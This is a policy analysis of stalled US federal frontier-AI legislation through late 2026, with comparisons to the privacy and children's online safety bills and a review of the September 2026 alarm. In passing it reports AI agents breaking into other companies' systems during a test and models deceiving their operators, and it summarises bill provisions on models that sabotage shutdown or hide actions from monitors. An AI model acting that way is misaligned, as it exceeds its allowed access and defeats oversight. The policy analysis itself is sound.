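The Senate version would have restricted states less. Its $500 million averaged $10 million a state, which California could have turned down to keep its own rules. If opponents were right that the whole broadband programme was at stake, refusing would have cost far more. Even a weak federal moratorium would have given governors a respectable reason to veto frontier bills, and Gavin Newsom had already vetoed one in 2024. California's SB 53 later supplied much of the FRONTIER Act's language, so the vote against the moratorium probably helped preserve a path to federal rules.

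Most of the state AI laws the Senate preserved had little to do with catastrophic risk. Nearly 100 were in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Many of the advocates' allies were defending those laws.

### The case for a single national rule

Companies have a reasonable complaint about state AI laws. A developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. Sam Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Small firms suffer more, because understanding a law costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google. Supporters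 of the moratorium also argued that delays caused by state laws would help China.

These arguments are weaker against frontier laws than against other state AI laws. Only three states have frontier laws, the three have much in common, and their heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers. The 2025 moratorium was also a crude remedy, since it would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws whether or not those laws conflicted. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* suggested that Congress could instead wait and preempt state laws if they caused trouble.

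Refusing every form of preemption may still work against safety advocates, because preemption is what companies would get in exchange for accepting audits and incident reporting. If federal audits would reduce risk more than the three state laws do, blocking that trade could leave the public less safe. Blocking the 2025 moratorium did not have this drawback, because its supporters had offered no federal rules in return.

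## Federal privacy and children's online safety bills as a comparison

Three years without a frontier AI law is a poor record only if comparable bills usually pass faster. Members of Congress were trying to pass a general privacy law and stronger protections for children online well before most of them had heard of frontier models. Both efforts have had large bipartisan majorities at some stage, but by early December 2026 neither had produced the law its supporters wanted.

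### How often bills become law

Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the sum of the yearly figures in the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). Of these, 274, or 1.7%, became law. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) described that Congress as unusually unproductive, but the present one may not do much better. By Legis1's count, it produced 101 new laws in its first 534 days.

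The overall rate is a poor guide to a serious proposal's chances, because members introduce many bills that they don't expect to pass. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced 521 funding bills on one day in March 2023, and none of them advanced. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that even House committee chairs averaged only about one law each, the lowest average since its data begin in 1973. The rate also leaves out bills that pass as part of other laws. None of Republican Don Bacon's 59 bills became law by itself, but Congress put much of the text of 11 of them into other laws.

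A bill's chances of becoming law improve as it advances. Of the 962 measures that passed their first chamber in 2023–24, 28% became law. The House passed 13.5% of the bills its members introduced in 2015–16, according to Brookings (2017), but roughly half that share in 2023–24. No bill regulating frontier developers has had a floor vote in either chamber, so 28% would overestimate their chances.

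### What lobbying campaigns achieve

Most campaigns outlast any single bill, so it also matters how often a campaign gets any change at all. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide the best evidence in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted towards the most active organisations, to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, including some that almost nobody outside the field had heard of. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for four years.

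| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues (69%) | 58 issues (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 (13%) | 13 (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

There was some change on 40 of the 98 issues (41%) within four years, and it was usually large. On 62 of the issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it.

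These figures overstate the chance of passing a law, because they include changes that presidents and agencies made without Congress. For example, when Congress dropped a provision to let African countries get cheap generic AIDS drugs, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. The sample also includes routine issues that few people opposed.

Money mattered less than Baumgartner and colleagues expected, partly because a well-funded campaign tends to attract well-funded opponents. One side had a large advantage in resources in only 19 of the 98 issues, but when that side was defending existing policy, it won six times out of seven. This is discouraging for small safety groups facing companies such as Meta, though less so when other large companies want a federal law for their own reasons.

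### The privacy bills

The United States has privacy laws for fields such as health and banking, but no general law on what companies may do with personal data. President Obama proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" in 2012, but Congress did not pass it. After California passed its own privacy law in 2018, many companies began asking Congress for a single national rule.

In 2019 the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell and Roger Wicker, wrote rival privacy proposals. They disagreed over preemption of state laws and over a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that break the law, and both issues have divided the parties ever since. Republicans and companies mostly want preemption and oppose a private right of action, while Democrats mostly want the reverse.

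The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise on state preemption and private lawsuits. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a two-year delay, allowed individuals to sue in limited circumstances. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. Both opponents were California Democrats, and one was Anna Eshoo, who later wrote an AI transparency bill with Don Beyer.

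The bill cleared committee by a margin of 51 votes, but two people who controlled the next steps opposed it, and it never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, objected that it did not guarantee everything California's law did. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would have handled it, considered its enforcement too weak.

In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, agreed on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. By June, House Republican leaders opposed it, and civil rights groups had turned against it because a new draft removed its protections against discrimination. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup on 27 June, minutes before it was due to start.

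House Republicans have since tried again with their own draft bill. At a hearing on 3 June 2026, supporters called it a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen state laws already in force, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September in *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). None had become law by early December.

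### The children's bills

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Senators Edward Markey and Josh Hawley proposed an update in 2019. Later versions, known as COPPA 2.0, would extend protection to teenagers under 17 and ban advertising targeted at minors.

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced in February 2022, would impose a duty of care requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to design their services so as not to harm minors, for example by encouraging eating disorders. The Senate passed KOSA and COPPA 2.0 together by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. A House committee approved its own versions that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson did not bring them to a vote, citing free speech concerns. Both bills lapsed in January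 2025.

Conservatives feared that regulators would use the duty of care against speech the regulators disliked, and civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove material useful to gay and transgender teenagers. Another objection is that a platform can't treat minors differently without finding out which users are minors. In June 2026, Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that a House version of KOSA would push services to check every user's age, despite a clause saying that the bill did not require it.

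The House passed that package by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (MediaPost, 2026) had already quoted Blumenthal as calling it "dead in the Senate". On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version of KOSA that required "reasonable care", leaving the two chambers to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In mid-November senators still hoped to put online safety provisions into the defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

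The Senate passed a children's safety package by a comfortable margin in 2024 and the House did so in 2026, but the two chambers have never passed the same package.

### The bill that passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House let it lapse. Both chambers passed it in 2025, the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

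The TAKE IT DOWN Act was easier to pass than KOSA partly because it targets nonconsensual intimate images, which almost nobody defends, so it did not require anyone to decide what harms a teenager. It also did not override state laws or give victims a new right to sue platforms. Meta and other large platforms supported it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Free speech groups warned that platforms would take down lawful images to be safe, but they had few allies in Congress.

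The closest equivalents in frontier AI would be a duty to report serious incidents or protection for whistleblowers, without audits, licences or preemption. Such a law would give safety advocates much less than the FRONTIER Act would, but the precedent suggests it would have a much better chance of passing.

### Why the broad bills stalled

The same few obstacles recur, and frontier AI bills face most of them.

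| Obstacle | Privacy | Children's safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Divided the parties from 2019, and cost the 2022 bill Pelosi's support | House sponsors changed their 2026 bill to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws | Divided supporters of the original FRONTIER Act |
| Lawsuits | Companies and most Republicans oppose a private right of action | Less central | Hawley wants companies to be liable, and other Republicans are mostly unconvinced |
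| Speech | A minor issue | The main objection, from left and right | A minor issue so far |
| Industry | Wants a national law, but a weak one | Meta and trade groups opposed the duty of care, while Snap and Microsoft supported KOSA | Many companies want a national law, with preemption |
| Leaders | Pelosi in 2022, Republican leaders in 2024 | Johnson in 2024 | Johnson has said that companies can regulate themselves |

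Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) covers the House changes. Preemption is the most important part of this comparison for AI, since the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium settled only that Congress would not override state laws without a federal replacement. Privacy legislators have been negotiating over what such a replacement should be for seven years.

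The record also suggests that opposition from a few leaders hurts a bill more than opposition from many members. Pelosi and Johnson each stopped a bill without needing to win a vote. A safety group that counts cosponsors could therefore badly overestimate its progress.

### What the failed bills produced

States have passed laws where Congress did not, but only partly because of the federal bills. California's privacy law came before the 2022 bill, and most other states followed California or one another. Federal influence is clearer in Maryland, which in May 2024, less than two years after the 53–2 vote, enacted limits on data collection that closely resemble those in the failed federal bill. Several states have also passed laws on children's use of social media, but technology trade groups have challenged many of them, and courts have blocked some.

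Companies changed some of their products. In September 2024, seven weeks after the Senate passed KOSA and one day before the House committee voted, Meta announced that Instagram would move teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. The timing suggests that Meta was responding to Congress, but dozens of states had been suing it over harm to children since 2023, which gave it reason to make the change anyway.

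Federal agencies moved more slowly. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finished updating its rule under the 1998 children's law, after a review that took more than five years. Companies now need separate consent from a parent before they share a child's data for advertising. The rule still covers only children under 13, because only Congress can raise the limit. The commission also began work on a general privacy rule in August 2022, while the compromise bill was pending, but never completed it.

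Frontier AI compares fairly well on this measure. Within about three years of the first Senate forum, three states had passed frontier AI laws and the federal government was testing models before release, although no statute required it.

### A rough base rate

If success means a federal law that places binding duties on frontier model developers, neither the chip bills nor a statute for the government's testing centre would count. Each bill can be counted as one attempt per Congress. Since 2019, sponsors have introduced a general privacy bill and an update to COPPA in four Congresses each, and KOSA in three. That makes eleven attempts and no law, counting the present Congress as a failure.

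Taken literally, a record of zero in eleven would mean that such laws never pass. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 7.7% per Congress

If the 7.7% chance per Congress stays constant, the chance of at least one success is 15% over four years (1 − (1 − 0.077)²) and 27% over eight (1 − (1 − 0.077)⁴). Including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which succeeded on its second attempt, raises the chance per Congress to 13.3% ((1 + 1) / (13 + 2)).

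In the study of 98 lobbying issues, a comparison from outside technology policy, significant change occurred on 17% of the issues within two years and 28% within four. Of the 81 issues without significant change after two years, ten (12%) changed significantly in the next two. If that 12% rate had held for another four years, the total would have reached 44%.

| Basis | Within two years | Within four | Within eight |
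|---|---|---|---|
| Broad technology bills only | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| The same, plus the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| Significant change on lobbying issues | 17% | 28% | 44% |

These numbers are sensitive to small changes. If KOSA becomes law this month as part of the defence bill, the first row starts at 15% instead of 8%. If the correction adds half a success and half a failure, an equally defensible choice, it starts at 4%. The eleven attempts are also not independent, since they faced many of the same leaders and lobbyists, and the two children's bills advanced together in 2024.

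The choice of cases matters even more. The privacy and children's safety bills are well known because they stalled. Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok in April 2024, only seven weeks after members introduced the bill. Including it in the comparison would raise the rate of passage.

The estimates still help in judging the safety advocates' record. With an 8% to 13% chance of passing a law in each Congress, a campaign would have no law after two Congresses 75% to 85% of the time. The frontier AI campaign has had about two Congresses. Even a skilled campaign would probably have failed to pass a law by now, so the lack of a statute is weak evidence about how skilled the advocates were.

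### How frontier AI differs

AI changes much faster than the problems the privacy bills address. A privacy bill from 2019 would still make sense today, whereas the Center for AI Policy's 2023 licensing threshold was out of date within a couple of years. If a frontier law takes as long as these comparisons suggest, its sponsors will have to rewrite it several times, and a draft prepared in advance will lose value unless somebody keeps it current.

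Faster AI progress also means more alarming incidents, which give Congress more reasons to act, but such incidents don't always lead to legislation. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg testified before both chambers, but no federal privacy law followed.

National security concerns give frontier AI bills a limited advantage that KOSA has never had. The privacy campaign's clearest federal success in years was a ban on data brokers selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. The ban was in the same package as the TikTok law, and it passed because it was aimed at foreign governments. The chip bills have advanced for a similar reason, but rivalry with China makes it harder to pass rules for American developers.

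The 2026 election result probably raises the odds of a frontier AI law, but less than safety advocates might hope. Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January 2027, which removes one of the most common ways for a bill to stall. But Cantwell, who opposed the 2022 privacy compromise, may be one of those chairs and could do the same to an AI bill. The Senate's three-fifths rule and the president's veto will also remain.

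Presidential opposition was among the strongest obstacles that Baumgartner and colleagues found. The administration actively defended existing policy on 18 of their issues, and only one of those changed significantly within two years. Of the 12 issues where the administration wanted change, seven changed significantly in that time. Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments and informal control of model releases. The chance of a frontier AI law in the 2027–28 Congress is therefore probably closer to 5% than 15%, unless Trump comes to want one or its sponsors get it into a bill he is unwilling to veto. A new president takes office in January 2029, and the four-year and eight-year estimates depend heavily on who that is.

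## The surge of alarm in September 2026 and the bills that were waiting

Low odds of passing a law in any one Congress matter less if a crisis can suddenly raise them and a suitable bill is ready. September 2026 was a test of that argument. Within about two weeks, warnings from inside the leading AI companies led the president, the Speaker and the Senate's leaders to address catastrophic risk in public. Several bills were already waiting, but none got a vote in either chamber.

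### An alarm from inside the industry

Pressure had been building since the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that in July employees of rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to prepare for a slowdown, although they did not ask any company to slow down yet. By early September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI had broken into other companies' systems, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

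In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products might threaten human existence. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Altman and Musk had both attended the first Senate forum three years earlier. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that technology executives there only "loosely endorsed" regulation and agreed on little about its form.

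President Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the six-week recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House went into recess anyway.

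Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's unfinished business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

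### What was available

Members had at least nine measures to choose from that month.

| Measure | First public | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | The senators' 2023 framework |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | June 2026 | Partly the concerns Moran raised at a 2025 hearing |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 2026 as a draft, July as a bill | Mostly state laws, above all California's |
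| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 2026 | The summer's incidents, with some language that resembles Hawley and Blumenthal's |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Reports of talks by July 2026 | A bill of November 2023 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | 3 September 2026 | The summer's incidents and the companies' own promises to pause |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | 3 September 2026 | Probably the same incidents |
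| Kill switch bill (Kennedy) | Mid-September 2026 | The September debate |
| Resolution for a Senate select committee on AI (Gallego) | September 2026 | Committees' competing claims to the subject |

Five of the nine bills existed before September, and two more appeared about a week before the resignation made news. Only Kennedy's bill clearly followed it. Solender wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, which fits the argument for having bills ready.

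The two smaller bills would place few requirements on companies. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He planned to seek unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI law was also unlikely in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

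### The bill to shut models down

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and on 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass it in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill therefore predates the September alarm, and it may not have been a response to the break-in at Hugging Face either. Its printed text is dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed the break-in only days before the bill was introduced. The sponsors had probably written most of it by the time of the disclosure.

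The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company would be subject to it if it offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

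- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

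Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had happened, the Secretary could order anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The text fits neither very well. It covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The government would have a good argument that the attack was no longer part of the test, but OpenAI could contest it. Mythos and Fable worried officials because of what they could do, and a dangerous capability is not a covered incident until a model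 acts on it or hides it. The bill would not cover a company that kept a dangerous model for internal use.

The phrase "loss-of-control scenario" is also a defined term in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki. Lieu and Moran's definition is narrower. It covers a model disobeying instructions only in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", so it would not cover a chatbot that replies in the wrong language. The overlap is modest evidence that the earlier bill gave later sponsors something to improve.

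### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds of system. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban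 systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

All other advanced development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

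Read literally, the ban might cover models already on sale, because the best of them arguably match people across a broad range of tasks and researchers have repeatedly caught them deceiving their operators in tests. Sanders and Casar may intend this, since the department in their bill would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The pause also has no fixed length, so it would last longer if the department were slow to write rules.

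Employees at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, but it was unlikely to pass, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had endorsed the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The day before the unveiling, Trump had told the United Nations that he would start calling AI "superintelligence", and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

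### The talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz

A law was most likely to come from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. As majority leader, Thune controlled the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would have to approve the bill. It grew out of Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill, but little seems to have carried over except their working relationship.

LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor, wrote that the Anthropic resignation had largely motivated the bill. The resignation can't have been the original motive, because on 30 July Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators were already close to proposing a bill. Punchbowl's sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The resignation probably revived a stalled negotiation.

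On 10 September the senators hoped to introduce the bill as early as the following week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, Gold reported a dispute over how far the bill should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Maria Cantwell, who was outside the talks, had publicly opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption in return for a weak federal standard.

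By 29 September the talks had stalled because, Cruz said, the senators lacked bipartisan agreement on the text. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold. He did not say which clause was the problem, but preemption and the strength of the federal standard are the most likely candidates.

Cruz's involvement was a change. In December 2024 he was among a few Republicans who kept AI measures out of must-pass bills, including one to put the AI Safety Institute into law, because he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach (Axios (2024)). Less than two years later he was negotiating over a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The September alarm doesn't explain this, since he was already negotiating by July. He had wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, and the draft would have done so.

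### The election and the contest to lead the Senate

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, taking eight Senate seats. Data centres and the AI building boom were among the issues voters mentioned most, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). Those worries differ from the ones that led Coxon to resign. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the election was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). In the week after the election, senators voted 73–25 to open debate on a Trump-endorsed energy bill that would make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

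Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for majority leader. A week later John Hickenlooper wrote to both men (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026), naming AI safety as one of three priorities on which voters would judge the party. He suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources. He also asked the next leader to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that improves AI without people in control.

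Van Hollen replied with an AI plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, liability for developers, a joint committee of both chambers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown. He said the Senate moved "like a glacier", much as Schumer had complained about committee hearings when he proposed the forums in 2023. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation". By 23 November, in a public tally, 16 senators backed Schumer and six backed Van Hollen, with most undeclared.

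Several members wanted a new committee. Ruben Gallego's resolution would give a Senate select committee the power to subpoena executives, and Lieu had privately suggested one for the House. They were responding to turf battles between committees, which were slowing AI bills, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. But Hickenlooper's committee would "complement" the existing ones, leaving open who writes the bill, as Schumer's working group did in 2024.

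House Democrats also made Lieu their caucus chair, and he wanted his shutdown bill passed before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But by early December, the AI measures closest to passing in the lame-duck session were the chip bills in the defence package.

### The requests of 2023 and the demands of 2026

Much of what Democrats and Sanders were demanding by late 2026 resembles what safety advocates had asked for in 2023.

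| Requested in 2023 | Closest demand in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tegmark: independent audits before release | Van Hollen: mandatory independent evaluation |
| Tegmark: liability for harm | Van Hollen: the same |
| Bengio: an off-switch in a regulator's hands | Lieu and Moran: shutdown orders from Homeland Security |
| Tegmark: a licence and a central authority | Sanders and Casar: approval by a new department |
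| The open letter: a six-month pause | Sanders and Casar: a pause until rules exist |
| Bourgon: an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Sanders and Casar: a permanent ban and international agreements |

Fewer powerful people have adopted the more ambitious requests. Both candidates for majority leader promised AI legislation, but only Sanders and Casar sponsored the ban. The advocates also have the weakest claim to credit for the popular demands, because others wanted them too. Hawley has his own reasons to favour liability, and the heads of the leading AI companies had broadly converged on testing by July. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that month that everyone at the frontier agreed "third parties should test out AI systems", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

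The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement is better evidence of the advocates' influence, although it has no close match among the main requests of 2023. Mark Beall warned Congress in 2025 about AI building its successors. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". By November, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen had both taken up the subject, and according to Reason, Casar called a ban a priority for the next Congress. The leading companies have little reason to promote the idea, since it would restrict work that uses about half of some companies' computing power. Hickenlooper, however, used the word "consider", as the 2024 roadmap often did.

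### Whether preparation paid off

According to Jason Green-Lowe, Congress was alarmed after the scare of spring 2023, but nobody had a bill to offer. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal could ask for a vote within about a week of the warnings, and Trahan and Obernolte could promote a text that already contained definitions, deadlines and penalties. Years of preparation had therefore done much to determine the options before Congress. Safety advocates had contributed, mostly through California's laws and research on deception and loss of control.

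Events explain better than advocacy why anyone was considering these proposals. The summer's break-ins gave sponsors their examples, and new cyber capabilities had twice pushed a deregulating administration into improvising controls before the alarm began. Without the advocates, an AI agent breaking into another company would still have produced hearings and bills. But events and advocacy are hard to separate. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is itself a safety organisation, and much of what alarmed senators could have come to light only through an investigation. Many of the employees who spoke out share the advocates' concerns.

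The events did not lead to a vote on any of the bills, and more preparation probably would not have changed that. Congress had plenty of bills but lacked a president willing to sign one, a Speaker willing to bring one to a vote, and agreement among the senators who controlled the committee. Solender compared the moment with earlier crises that led to bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, but in each of those cases President Biden wanted to sign the bill.

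The number of bills may even have been a minor handicap. They assigned oversight to four different departments, namely Energy, Commerce, Homeland Security and a new one that Congress would have to create. Each choice gave a different committee a claim to jurisdiction. Safety groups could have concentrated on one bill, but unity would not have guaranteed passage, since the 2022 privacy bill cleared its committee almost unanimously and still did not become law.

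If the preparation succeeds, it will be after January, when Democratic chairs can take up these bills. The chairs will need to revise them first. The Kill Switch Act, for example, exempts structured testing, the setting in which OpenAI's agents began their attack.
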